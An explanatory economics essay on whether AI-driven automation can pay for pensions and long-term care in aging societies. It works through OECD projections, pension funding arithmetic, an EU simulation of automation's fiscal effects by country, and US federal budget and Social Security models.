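# Can AI Labor Fund Pensions and Care in Shrinking, Aging Societies?

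## How pensions and care are paid for, and what automation changes

Population aging is a rise in the share of older people in a population, caused by people living longer and having fewer children. It strains public budgets because in most rich countries workers' taxes and social contributions pay for retirees' pensions and much of their care. Many governments hope that AI labor, meaning work that AI systems or robots do in place of paid workers, will make up for the shortage of workers. Whether it can depends on where the money for pensions and care comes from.

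### The size of the bill

Demographers track aging with the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people of working age. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, counts ages 20 to 64 as working age. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* puts the average for its members at 21 in 1994, 33 in 2024 and a projected 55 in 2054. Part of that rise comes from a shrinking working-age population, which is projected to fall by more than 30% in Japan and more than 35% in Korea over the next four decades.

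These projections use United Nations population forecasts, which have long overestimated fertility. In 1994 the UN expected women in OECD countries to have 2.01 children each by 2025, but its 2024 edition puts the figure at 1.46, according to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*. If the UN is still overestimating fertility, the ratios will be higher than projected.

Pensions are the largest item. The OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions* puts spending on old-age and survivors' pensions in OECD countries at 8.1% of GDP, or about 18% of government spending, based on the latest data, mostly for 2021. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*, which has slightly different coverage, starts at 8.8% of GDP and projects spending to 2050.

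| | People 65+ per 100 aged 20–64, 2024 | Same, 2054 | Public pensions, % of GDP, 2023–24 | Same, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 32.6 | 55.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| European Union | 36.0 | 59.6 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| United States | 30.8 | 42.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Japan | 54.9 | 80.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Korea | 29.3 | 84.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |

Korea's pension figures cover only its National Pension, which dates from 1988 and has few full-career retirees so far.

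In the table, pension spending rises far less than the dependency ratios. If OECD pension spending followed the dependency ratio, it would reach about 14% of GDP by 2050 instead of 10%. The OECD attributes the difference largely to existing laws that raise retirement ages and let future pensions fall behind wages. So governments have closed much of the projected pension gap by promising retirees less relative to what workers earn.

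Health and care have no comparable lever. Long-term care means help with daily tasks such as eating, bathing and moving about, at home or in an institution. It cost 1.8% of GDP in 2023, and public sources paid four-fifths of that, according to the OECD's *Long-term care spending and unit costs*. Some countries pay the public share from general taxes, while others, including Japan and Germany, run compulsory care insurance alongside the pension system. *Future long-term care expenditure trajectories across OECD countries* (Blavet, Lorenzoni and Rapp) estimates how care spending has changed with age and disability since 2003 and extends that relationship into the future. It projects that public spending on long-term care will almost double by 2050, to 2.8% of GDP, while public health spending rises from 5.5% to 8.8%.

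*The fiscal impact of population ageing* (Koutsogeorgopoulou and Morgavi, 2025) uses the OECD's long-term model to project that total pressure on the average OECD budget will grow by nearly 6¼ points of GDP between 2024 and 2060 if policy stays as it is. It attributes more than 40% of the increase to aging.

### Pay-as-you-go pensions

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go: the contributions of today's workers go straight out again as today's pensions. The scheme balances when money in equals money out. Bertrand (2025), in *Pay-As-You-Go Pension System*, a set of university lecture slides, writes the balance like this:

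contribution rate × average wage × number of workers = average pension × number of retirees

Dividing both sides by the average wage and the number of workers gives the rate that the scheme has to charge:

contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (retirees ÷ workers)

The first term on the right is a replacement rate, the average pension of everyone now retired as a percentage of the average wage of everyone now working. The better-known replacement rate of 63% in the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance* is instead the after-tax pension that an average earner starting a full career today can expect, as a percentage of after-tax wages.

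Suppose the average pension is 50% of the average wage and there are 0.5 retirees per worker. The contribution rate is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25% of wages. If aging raises the number of retirees per worker to 0.8, the rate becomes 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. In 2024, mandatory pension contributions for an average earner were 18.8% of pay on average across the OECD, 9% in Korea and 33% in Italy, according to the OECD's *Mandatory pension contributions*. Several countries keep the rate down by paying part of the cost from general taxes instead.

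The number of retirees per worker is usually higher than the old-age dependency ratio. Bongaarts (2004) points out that pensioners generally outnumber people over 65, since many draw a reduced pension earlier. Many people of working age also have no job. On average in the OECD, only 65.5% of those aged 55 to 64 work. Governments therefore have some room to lower the number of retirees per worker by encouraging later retirement, since each person who keeps working means one fewer pensioner and one more contributor.

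Suppose AI makes workers more productive and the average wage rises 20% after inflation, with 0.8 retirees per worker as before. If pensions rise in step with wages, the average pension also goes up 20%. Workers and retirees are both richer, but the replacement rate stays at 50% and the contribution rate stays at 40%.

If pensions rise only with prices while real wages grow 20%, the replacement rate drops from 50% to about 42% (0.5 ÷ 1.2), and the contribution rate falls from 40% to about 33%. The whole saving comes from pensioners falling behind workers, though their pensions still buy what they bought before. Real wages would have to rise 60% to bring the contribution rate back to 25% this way. The saving also fades in schemes that base each new pension on recent wages, because new retirees start on higher pensions.

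Indexation, the rule for raising pensions each year, determines how much a pension system gains from growth. According to *Pensions' purchasing power risk*, an older OECD paper, indexing to prices is much more common than indexing to wages, and governments have often overridden their own rules. Some are still moving toward prices. Slovenia, for example, is giving inflation more weight and wages less, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. Japan goes further and reduces its increases as the number of contributors falls.

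At a fixed contribution rate, contribution revenue grows as fast as the total wage bill, which grows by roughly the sum of average wage growth and employment growth. The OECD recommends tying pensions to that sum for this reason. In Korea, where the working-age population is expected to shrink by a little over 1% a year, average wages have to rise by about that much every year just to keep total contributions from falling, unless a larger share of people work.

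### Reserve funds

A reserve fund is money that a pension system has saved and invested to help pay future pensions. More than two-thirds of OECD countries have one. The OECD's *Assets earmarked for retirement* puts these funds' assets at 11.4% of the countries' combined GDP at the end of 2024, with Korea at 47.6% and Japan at 42.7%. Some funds cover short-term shortfalls, while others help the system through a period with unusually many retirees.

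If AI raises profits, a reserve fund can gain because it can own shares and earn capital income, whereas contributions come out of wages. The income would be modest, though. A fund worth 47.6% of GDP that earned 4% a year above inflation would bring in about 1.9% of GDP, while Korean pension spending is projected at 6.3% of GDP in 2050. Spending the whole return would also leave the fund no growth beyond inflation. The American fund, the largest in dollars, holds only special government bonds, so its interest comes from the Treasury and does not rise with profits.

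### How growth can miss the tax base

The examples so far assume that wages grow when output grows, but with automation, output can grow without wages growing too. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, whereas augmentation makes workers more productive in the tasks they keep. Automation tends to lower the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

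An economy that produces 100 with a labor share of 60% has a wage bill of 60. If automation raises output to 120 and the labor share falls to 50%, the wage bill is still 60. A pension scheme that charges 25% of wages still collects 15, even though the economy is a fifth larger, because all of the extra 20 goes to the owners of capital.

Most governments tax those owners, but at lower rates than they tax workers. The labor–capital tax gap is the difference between the average tax rate on wages and the average rate on capital income. Suppose, for illustration, that the rates are 40% on wages and 20% on capital income. Before automation, the government in this example raises 24 from wages and 8 from capital, or 32 in all. Afterwards it raises 24 and 12, or 36. Revenue grows by an eighth and output by a fifth, so revenue falls from 32% of output to 30%. If public spending was 32 before automation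 and did not change, the government would have a surplus of 4. If spending grew in line with output, the government would have a deficit of 2.4, or 2% of output.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how automation affects European budgets. For each percentage point that labor's share of income falls, the budget loses one percent of output multiplied by the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital. At existing tax rates, only a fall in spending relative to the economy can make up for this loss. In the paper's main scenario for the EU, the deficit widens by nearly one percentage point of GDP even though automation makes the economy 12% larger.

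*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, stresses two other ways a government can lose revenue, which my example leaves out. If the profits go to a company with its headquarters abroad, the government may have no right to tax them. In my example, revenue would have stayed at 32 if the extra 20 had gone to foreign owners who paid no local tax. And if AI makes goods and services cheaper or free, households are better off without any additional income to tax. In the paper's simulation of an average OECD country, ten years of revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower across six scenarios, and the loss reached 28% once the government also supported displaced workers. The paper does not present these figures as a forecast, and the range mostly shows how much the results depend on the assumptions.

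### Why care gets more expensive

Helping someone bathe and dress takes a caregiver about as long as it did thirty years ago. When productivity growth in other industries pushes wages up, care providers have to raise pay too or lose their staff, so care costs more even though no one receives more of it. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who argued in 1967 that city budgets would keep rising because schools and hospitals had little scope for productivity growth.

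Rising wages can make care more expensive relative to manufactured goods even if care can be automated. If pay makes up 80% of the cost of care and 50% of the cost of a manufactured good, a 20% wage rise adds 16% to the cost of care and 10% to the cost of the good. Bastani and colleagues find that the relative cost of care rises even when automation advances equally fast in public services and in the market. People also do not cut back much on care when it becomes more expensive, so its share of spending rises.

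Wage growth thus pulls the two halves of old-age spending apart. It makes price-indexed pensions easier to afford and care harder.

### Two shortages

Care needs public money because few older people could pay for it themselves. On average across 22 OECD countries and regions, home care for someone with severe needs costs nearly three times the median income of older people. The OECD estimates that in Finland it costs more than seven times that income, and that public cover reduces the bill to 22% of that income.

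But a budget surplus does not supply care workers. OECD countries had 5 long-term care workers for every 100 people over 65 in both 2013 and 2023, according to the OECD's *Long-term care workers*. Keeping that level of staffing as the population ages would require a growing share of the workforce. At the OECD's average dependency ratio, it takes 1.6 care workers per 100 people of working age now and would take 2.8 in 2054, or 4.2 at Korea's ratio for that year. The work pays badly, more than a third of the staff are part-time, and European countries rely increasingly on migrants, who made up 21% of care workers in 2024, up from 14% ten years earlier.

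Higher pay would attract more people to care work, but it would also raise the cost of care, and care providers would still be competing with every other employer for workers. AI labor could help indirectly if it did enough office and factory work to free people for care. That depends on displaced workers being willing to take care jobs at wages that public budgets can cover. Machines in care homes could help directly by saving staff hours, but they ease the budget only if they cost less than the hours they replace.

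A growth forecast alone is therefore little use for judging whether pensions and care can be funded. That depends on how much extra output automation brings, who receives it (workers, owners at home, owners abroad, or customers through lower prices), and how the government taxes what each group receives. It also depends on how spending changes in the meantime, as pensions follow their indexation rule and the cost of care follows wages.

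## The European Union: a simulation of automation and the budget

Bastani and colleagues modeled an economy that pays for health care, schools and much of long-term care through taxes instead of fees, as most EU countries do. They fitted the model to 2023 EU data and simulated machines taking over some of the work. The deficit widens in their main scenario, but that result depends on how quickly the government lets public services and cash benefits grow.

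### Tasks, machines and wages

The model has two sectors. Companies in the market sector produce everything households buy. The public-service sector covers public administration, defense, education, health care and social work, and the government provides its output for free. Work in both sectors consists of many small tasks. Machines can do some of them, and only people can do the rest.

In the simulation, every task takes an equal share of a sector's costs, so the share of tasks that people do equals the share of the sector's income that goes to wages. The starting point therefore comes from the national accounts. In 2023, wages made up 46.1% of value added (what a sector produces minus the inputs it buys) in the market sector and 77.6% in public services, so machines count as doing about 54% of market tasks and 22% of public-service tasks. These figures are a poor measure of robot use,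 because "machines" here means all capital, including office buildings and the homes people own.

In the simulation, a machine initially does a task for 20% less than a worker. Bastani and colleagues base this on an estimate that AI cuts labor costs by about 27% on average in the tasks it affects. The experiments behind that estimate tested AI that assists workers, so applying a similar figure to AI that replaces them is a guess.

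When machines take over a market task, the product becomes cheaper to make. Companies can rent as many machines as they want at the world price, so they expand and compete for a fixed number of workers until higher wages have used up the saving. Wages therefore rise even though labor's share of income falls. Higher wages raise costs most in public services because these employ more people for each euro of output, which is the Baumol effect again.

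### The budget equation

The model compares what the government spends on public services with what it collects from taxes on wages, capital income and private consumption. Everything is a share of value added:

budget gap = public services − (labor tax rate × labor share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption)

The EU tax rates are 37.0% on wages, 19.6% on capital income and, by coincidence, also 19.6% on consumption. Per 100 of value added, the EU figures give:

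18.3 − (0.370 × 51.9) − (0.196 × 48.1) − (0.196 × 81.7) = −26.3

The result is negative because these taxes bring in 26.3 more than public services cost. That money goes to the rest of the budget, most of all to pensions and other cash benefits, which came to 17.6% of value added. Bastani and colleagues first assume that the rest of the budget keeps pace with the economy. Fiscal pressure is then the change in the gap:

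fiscal pressure = (1.196 × change in public services' share) − (0.174 × change in labor share)

The 0.174 is the gap between the tax rates on labor (37.0%) and capital (19.6%). The 1.196 is 1 plus 0.196 because, when a point of value added moves from private consumption to public services, the government pays for it and also loses the 19.6% consumption tax.

### A larger economy and a wider deficit

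In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 percentage points of market tasks and another 2.5 points of public-service tasks. Labor's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012, so a change this large would take decades at that pace.

The market sector produces 81.7% of value added and public services 18.3%, so the labor share falls by about 0.817 × 5 + 0.183 × 2.5, or 4.5 points. Multiplying this by the tax gap gives lost tax revenue of 4.5 × 0.174 ≈ 0.79 points of value added. The Baumol effect adds only 0.09 points to the deficit. Wages rise by 2.8% and public services become 1.5% more expensive relative to market goods, but households then want slightly fewer of them, so the share of spending that goes to public services barely changes. The two effects together widen the deficit by 0.87 points after rounding.

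The table shows the flows of money per 100 of value added before automation. It measures output in terms of market goods, so growth is 12.6%, slightly above the 12.3% in real terms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | 100 | 112.6 |
| Wages | 51.9 | 53.3 |
| Capital income | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| Tax on wages | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| Tax on capital income | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Tax on consumption | 16.0 | 18.0 |
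| Cost of public services | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| Left for the rest of the budget | 26.3 | 28.7 |

Every tax brings in more. After paying for public services, the government has about 9% more money for other spending. But that spending would have to grow by 12.6% to keep its share of the economy, and the shortfall is the 0.87 points.

These figures assume that the government provides as many public services as households would choose if they paid the full cost themselves, in which case services grow by 11.3% in real terms. If the government instead freezes services, with the same number of school places, hospital treatments and care hours, the deficit narrows by 1.54 points. Services' share of the economy then falls by about 2 points, while private consumption grows by 17%. Services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, so AI labor would pay for roughly two-thirds of the extra services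 that people want.

Bastani and colleagues do not predict which path governments will choose. In an aging society, though, a freeze would mean less help for each person who needs it. *EU population to decline from 2029, east-west demographic divide widens* (Nuttall, 2026) reports a European Commission projection that the number of people needing support will rise from 36 million to 48 million by 2070. The same care hours would then give each person a quarter less. For care, the scenario in which services follow demand is the better guide, but even that may underestimate spending, because demand in the model rises in step with income, whereas health spending in the United States has risen faster than income.

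More services also require more staff. The model's formulas imply that the share of workers in public services rises from 27% to 29% in the benchmark, even though machines do more of that work. The extra staff come from the market sector, so automation there frees people for care. However, the model assumes that they accept public jobs at the going wage.

### Automating public services or equipping their staff

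Automating public services faster does not help the budget when services follow demand, even if they are expensive because they need so many people. In the simulation, if machines take over 5 points of market tasks and no public service tasks, the deficit widens by 0.83 points. If they also take over 5 points of public service tasks, it widens by 0.92 points.

This is because the market sector sets wages, so automating tasks in hospitals or ministries leaves total wages unchanged. All the extra income goes to owners of capital, and governments tax it at a lower rate than wages. The loss from the tax base grows from 0.70 to 0.87 points. Services get cheaper, which cuts the cost of the Baumol effect from 0.12 to 0.05 points, but that saving is smaller than the increase in the loss.

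People still benefit, because they get 13.0% more public services instead of 9.7% more. The government uses the efficiency gain to expand services, so none of it reduces the deficit. If the government froze services, automating them would narrow the deficit further, by 1.78 points instead of 1.29.

Unlike automation, augmentation makes workers more productive without moving any tasks to machines, as when AI helps a teacher prepare lessons faster or a doctor reach a diagnosis. Public services get cheaper, and the tax base does not shift toward capital because labor's share of income in each sector stays the same. Households want more services at the lower cost, but not enough to use up the saving. Based on the paper's formulas and the EU data, making public-service workers 10% more productive would narrow the deficit by about 0.4 points. The same gain for market workers alone would widen it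 by about 0.4 points, because wages would rise across the economy and public employers would have to match them.

It is unclear whether AI will help public-service workers as much as others. Bastani and colleagues cite Swedish research that found AI had less potential to raise efficiency in welfare services than in the rest of the economy, although the difference shrank between 2013 and 2022. In *The macroeconomic impact of ageing, EU immigration policy and pension expenditures*, Pinkus and Kirkegaard (2025) see only limited scope for robots to replace long-term care staff.

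### Why Slovakia loses more than Luxembourg

Bastani and colleagues applied the benchmark scenario to each of the 27 member states. In every state, the deficit widened when services followed demand and narrowed when services were frozen, but the size of the change varied a lot.

| | Tax on wages, % | Tax on capital income, % | Tax gap, points | Change in deficit, services follow demand | Change in deficit, services frozen |
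|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 38.3 | 9.2 | 29.1 | +1.43 | −0.98 |
| Italy | 44.2 | 19.9 | 24.3 | +1.20 | −1.28 |
| Germany | 36.0 | 18.5 | 17.5 | +0.86 | −1.30 |
| France | 39.0 | 27.4 | 11.6 | +0.59 | −1.93 |
| Netherlands | 30.2 | 23.1 | 7.1 | +0.42 | −2.53 |
| Luxembourg | 34.5 | 27.2 | 7.3 | +0.41 | −2.02 |
| EU | 37.0 | 19.6 | 17.4 | +0.87 | −1.54 |

Slovakia and Luxembourg tax wages at fairly similar rates, but Luxembourg taxes capital income almost three times as heavily as Slovakia does. The labor share falls by about 4.6 points in both, which costs 4.6 × 0.291 ≈ 1.33 points in Slovakia and 4.6 × 0.073 ≈ 0.33 in Luxembourg. The Baumol effect adds about 0.1 points in each.

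The ranking of countries is less reliable than the general pattern. National accounts record self-employed people's earnings as a mix of wages and profits, and the main calculation treats all of it as capital income. When Bastani and colleagues counted two-thirds of it as wages, Greece dropped from second place to twenty-third, but the EU figure fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

Governments could also raise tax rates, which the simulation holds fixed. In the benchmark, the missing 0.87 points could come from a modest increase in either the EU's tax on capital income, from 19.6% to about 21.3%, or its consumption tax, to about 20.7%. But taxes do not affect investment in the model, so it cannot show whether a higher tax on capital income would drive some of the new machines elsewhere.

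### Pensions reverse the result

The results so far assume that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy, but few pension rules work that way. If all cash benefits follow wages instead, they rise by 2.8% while value added rises by 12.6%. Their share of value added then falls by 1.5 points, from 17.6% to 17.6 × 1.028 ÷ 1.126 ≈ 16.1%. If they follow prices, their share falls by 2.0 points. The deficit had widened by 0.87 points, so the budget ends up better off by roughly 0.6 points with wage indexation and 1.1 points with price indexation. The saving on cash benefits is larger than the increase in the deficit in all nine EU scenarios in the paper's main grid.

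The relief comes entirely from benefits growing more slowly than the economy. When pensions are indexed to wages, pensioners keep up with workers, but both fall behind the owners of capital. A pension scheme funded only by contributions still gains nothing, and the gain is in the rest of the budget, where revenue from capital income rises by 23%. If governments wanted pensioners to share in the growth, they would have to spend that money on pensions, which would reduce the relief.

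Not all cash benefits are pensions, and unemployment or family benefits may follow other rules. Public pensions cost 11.4% of EU GDP in 2022, according to the Finnish Centre for Pensions' *EU's pension expenditure projection up to 2070*. That is about 12.6% of value added, because GDP also includes taxes on products. If only pensions followed wages and other benefits kept pace with the economy, the relief would be about 1.1 points, still slightly more than the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. Income tax on pensions would reduce this further. If pensioners paid back a fifth of their pensions in tax, the relief would roughly equal the increase in the deficit.

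The relief also depends on wages rising, which depends on investment. In the benchmark, the capital stock grows by 23%. Bastani and colleagues also simulated a case in which it cannot grow, as might happen in the short run. Output then rises by only 0.6%, and wages fall by more than 9% because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. The deficit widens by 0.47 points if services follow demand. Indexing benefits to wages would still save about 1.6 points, but only by cutting pensions by more than 9% in real terms. Indexing them to prices would save nothing, because the economy would hardly be growing.

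### When foreign investors own the machines

These results assume that EU residents own the machines. Ieong and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that most AI profits will go to companies with headquarters abroad. Bastani and colleagues consider the extreme case in which foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds, so residents own about 80% of the total. If governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit widens by 2.9 points of value added, whether services follow demand or stay frozen.

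With frozen services, about 11% of value added goes to foreign owners. The government would have taxed that income at 19.6% when residents received it and again at 19.6% when they spent it, so it loses nearly 4.5 points of revenue. Freezing services saves 1.54 points, leaving a net loss of 2.9 points. The result is about the same when services follow demand, because residents' income now grows only through wages and they can afford few extra services.

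The deficit widens much less if governments tax capital income where companies use the machines. Foreign owners then pay the 19.6%, and the increase is 0.8 points if services follow demand and 0.2 if they are frozen. Most of the remaining loss is consumption tax that governments miss because the owners spend their money abroad. The tax could lead foreign owners to charge more or invest less, which the model leaves out.

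If governments taxed only residents, indexing pensions to wages would offset about 1.8 of the 2.9 points lost. If they levied the tax where the machines run, the savings would more than cover the loss. The 2.9-point loss is probably close to a worst case, since Europeans would own some of the new capital and also own shares in foreign companies. The problem also extends beyond Europe, and Japan already pays foreign companies for AI.

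### What aging adds

The model does not include aging. The size of the workforce and the number of people drawing benefits stay fixed, so the simulated deficits come on top of the cost of aging.

The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report projects that public spending on pensions, health care, long-term care and education will rise by 1.2 points of GDP, from 24.4% in 2022 to 25.6% in 2070, according to the Council of the European Union's *Fiscal sustainability challenges arising from ageing* (2024). The benchmark deficit of 0.87 points of value added equals 0.79 points of GDP, about two-thirds of that rise. So if services follow demand and benefits grow with the economy, automation adds to the cost of aging instead of paying for it.

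As in the OECD's projections, the rise is small partly because pensions are set to fall behind wages. *Ageing cost projections* (Moshammer and Schroth, 2024) estimates that demography alone would raise euro area pension spending by 6.2 points of GDP by 2070. Lower pensions relative to wages offset 2.9 points of that, and changes in retirement rules and higher employment offset another 2.4. Price indexation would lower pensions relative to wages even further than governments already plan, and governments do not always stick to such plans. Spain's projected spending on aging in 2070 is 7 points of GDP higher than in the previous report, partly because it reversed some earlier pension reforms.

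Some of the simulated growth may not be extra either. The Ageing Report assumes that the EU economy will grow by 1.3% a year on average, with all long-run growth coming from productivity because the labor force is shrinking. At that rate, the economy would grow by 12% in about nine years. If the productivity growth that the Commission already expects comes from AI, part of the 12% is already in the projections. The shift from wages to profits would still reduce revenue.

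The simulation also leaves out unemployment by assuming that everyone whose task is automated finds other work at the same wage. If some did not, governments would collect less tax on wages and pay more in benefits, so Bastani and colleagues expect that their results understate fiscal pressure.

The scenarios are illustrations without dates or probabilities, unlike the US budget model in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), which runs to 2036. The deficit widens by 0.17 points if machines take over 1 more point of market tasks and half a point of public-service tasks, and by 1.77 points if they take over 10 and 5 points. Changing the inputs matters less. For example, if machines initially save 30% instead of 20%, the benchmark figure rises from 0.87 to 0.92.

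EU governments may have to tighten their budgets for aging long before they know which scenario they are in. Under the fiscal rules that took effect in 2024, a country with high debt or a large deficit has to put its debt on a falling path that accounts for the next decade's projected aging costs. *Ageing costs, public debt sustainability and EU fiscal rules* (Gökten and Heimberger, 2026) finds that modest changes in how the calculation treats those costs can substantially change how much tightening it requires. After the first four to seven years, the calculation assumes that fiscal policy stays the same except for aging costs. A government that expected AI to lower its pension costs could count on those savings only if the official projections included them. The next update of those projections is due by the summer of 2027.

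## The United States: a model of the federal budget under an AI boom

The US federal government borrows about 6% of GDP a year, and its public pension system will soon use up its reserve. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting in 2026 that growth was the only way out of debt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?* Elon Musk has called AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing" that can solve the US debt crisis (Pringle 2026, *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*).

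### From a productivity boom to the deficit

Harris and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, modeled what an AI boom would do to the federal budget over ten years. The model starts with a jump in productivity. Output grows, which raises tax revenue and makes existing debt smaller relative to the economy, and interest rates also rise. Any boom would have these effects. Harris and colleagues then add effects they expect from AI in particular, such as longer lives and fewer people working.

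The model has four scenarios. In the first, a traditional boom, productivity rises across the economy and nothing else changes. The second adds labor market disruption, the third centers on health, and the fourth combines the other three.

The traditional boom cuts the deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. In 2036 the government borrows over $2 trillion less than it otherwise would, or almost 5% of GDP. The budget before interest moves into surplus, so the remaining deficit is entirely interest on the debt. But Pringle reports that the AI-specific forces undo between half and two-thirds of the improvement. That would leave a deficit of roughly 4% to 5% of GDP, not far below today's.

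### What each force costs

*AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) gives the size of most of these forces. Building data centers and chip factories raises the demand for savings, which pushes up interest rates and adds about $60 billion to federal interest costs by 2036. An arms race in military AI adds more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade, or about $35 billion a year on average. Both forces are small compared with half to two-thirds of $2.2 trillion, which is $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year.

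Most of the loss must therefore come from the other three forces. Better diagnosis and treatment could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, all drawing pensions and public health insurance. Six million fewer people could be in work, a drop similar to the one during the COVID-19 pandemic but probably permanent. Those without jobs would pay less tax, and some would claim food assistance or disability benefits. If each extra retiree and each missing worker cost the budget $50,000 a year, an illustrative figure, these two forces would cost $450 billion. Adding interest and defense brings the total to about half of the $1.1 trillion. The rest would have to come from the shift of income from labor to capital and from the missing workers' lost output.

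That shift also widens the deficit in Bastani and colleagues' European simulation. In the US, personal income taxes bring in 52% of federal revenue and corporate taxes only about 6%. Shareholders pay tax on a rise in price only when they sell, and many never do. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026) reports that American pre-tax corporate profits rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year. The small share of revenue that comes from profits is one reason for proposals to tax AI directly.

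AI could raise or lower health spending. Administration takes about a quarter of spending in federal health programs, and AI could cut much of that. But if people live longer or AI makes more conditions treatable, they will use more care. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) estimates that AI's effects on death rates, health care prices and demand for treatment could raise the annual deficit in 2044 by 1.63% of GDP or lower it by 0.82%. Automating paperwork would save little on long-term care, which is mostly staff time.

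### How Social Security collects and pays

Social Security, the US public pension system, is mostly pay-as-you-go. Employers and employees together pay a tax of 12.4% on earnings up to a ceiling, which was $184,500 in 2026. The combined tax is therefore $22,878 whether a worker earns $184,500 or $1 million. The ceiling rises with average wages, but pay at the top can rise faster. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the annual report on the system's finances, projects that 17.5% of covered earnings will be above the ceiling in 2035. The tax does not apply to profits, dividends or rents, so the system loses 12.4 cents for every dollar that moves from wages below the ceiling to profits.

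The formula for a new pension is tied to wages. It takes a worker's 35 highest-earning years, scales up the earnings from each year by the growth in average wages since then, and calculates a monthly average. For people who turned 62 in 2026, the pension is 90% of the first $1,286 of that average, 32% of the part between $1,286 and $7,749, and 15% of anything above. A monthly average of $5,000 gives a pension of about $2,346 at full retirement age, or 47% of those earnings.

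The two thresholds also rise with average wages. If everyone's wages had been 20% higher throughout, the worker's average would be $6,000, and the thresholds and the pension would both be 20% higher. The pension would still replace 47% of earnings. After a person becomes eligible, the pension rises only with consumer prices, so faster wage growth raises revenue immediately but spending only gradually.

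Social Security already spends more than it collects. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026) projects that costs will rise from 15.2% of taxable payroll (earnings up to the Social Security tax ceiling) in 2025 to 20.0% in 2100, while revenue stays between 13% and 13.5%. The retirement trust fund is projected to run out in 2032, and the law would then cut pensions by 22% to match revenue. Over 75 years, the gap averages 4.42% of taxable payroll, or 1.5% of GDP. To close it through the payroll tax alone, Congress would have to raise the rate immediately from 12.4% to nearly 17% and keep it there.

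### How much of the gap faster growth closes

The trustees recalculate the gap with one assumption changed at a time:

| Assumption | 75-year gap, % of taxable payroll |
|---|---|
| Trustees' central projection | 4.42 |
| Real wages grow 1.74% a year from 2035 instead of 1.14% | 3.27 |
| Real wages grow 0.53% a year from 2035 | 5.61 |
| Death rates fall 1.24% a year from 2035 instead of 0.73% | 5.20 |
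| 81.0% of earnings fall below the ceiling in 2035 instead of 82.5% | 4.62 |
| Women have 2.10 children each instead of 1.75 | 3.67 |

Each extra 0.1 percentage point of annual real wage growth reduces the gap by about 0.19% of payroll. If wages grew by 1.74% a year until 2100, instead of the 1.14% the trustees expect, about a quarter of the gap would close. A full extra point would close about 43%. Reason (2026) describes the technology boom of 1995 to 2005 as having raised productivity growth by about one point, but the extra growth would now have to last for the rest of the century rather than a decade. Closing the whole gap would take about 2.3 extra points, or real wage growth of 3.4% a year, three times the expected rate.

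These figures are for wage growth. If productivity grew 0.6 points faster but half of the gain went to profits, wages would grow only 0.3 points faster, and the improvement would shrink from a quarter of the gap to about an eighth. Raises for people above the ceiling would add nothing to payroll tax. If AI lengthened lives, pensions would cost more. Combining the faster wage growth in the table with the faster fall in death rates improves the balance by about 0.4 points (1.15 − 0.78), less than a tenth of the gap. This is a rough estimate because it ignores how the two effects interact.

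If AI raised real wages by an extra percentage point a year for the five years before the fund ran out, payroll would be about 5% larger and spending would hardly change. The automatic cut in 2032 would then be about 18% instead of 22%.

Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, is more pessimistic. In Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026), he argues that growth would do little to curb Social Security spending because claims follow average wages. New pensions do follow wages, but pensions already being paid rise only with prices, so the trustees' projected gap shrinks when wages grow faster. Other changes can still outweigh that effect. The trustees raised their productivity forecast for the next decade in 2026, HousingWire (2026) reports, but the gap widened from 3.82% to 4.42% of payroll because they also expected fewer births and less immigration, and because a new tax law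 cut revenue.

### Aging and AI pull interest rates in opposite directions

Harris and colleagues expect AI to raise interest rates, but aging may push them down. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, studies AI and aging together using a general-equilibrium model, in which wages, interest rates and investment all adjust to one another. Working-age households in the model decide how much to save and how many children to have, and companies produce with workers, ordinary capital and AI capital.

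When AI improves, companies want more capital, which raises returns and interest rates. When people expect to live longer, they save more for retirement, which increases the supply of capital and lowers returns. Yango shows that these opposite effects do not depend on the preferences the model gives households. In a country that is aging while it adopts AI, rates could therefore rise less than they would from an AI boom alone.

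A smaller rise in interest rates would considerably reduce federal debt. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use CBO's projections to estimate that if faster growth left interest rates unchanged, debt after 30 years would be lower by a further 12% of GDP.

The model fits the United States imperfectly. Retirees in the model have no public pension and live on their own savings. Americans who count on Social Security have less reason to save for a longer life, so aging probably lowers interest rates by less than it does in the model. The model's economy is also closed, while the US Treasury borrows from investors all over the world.

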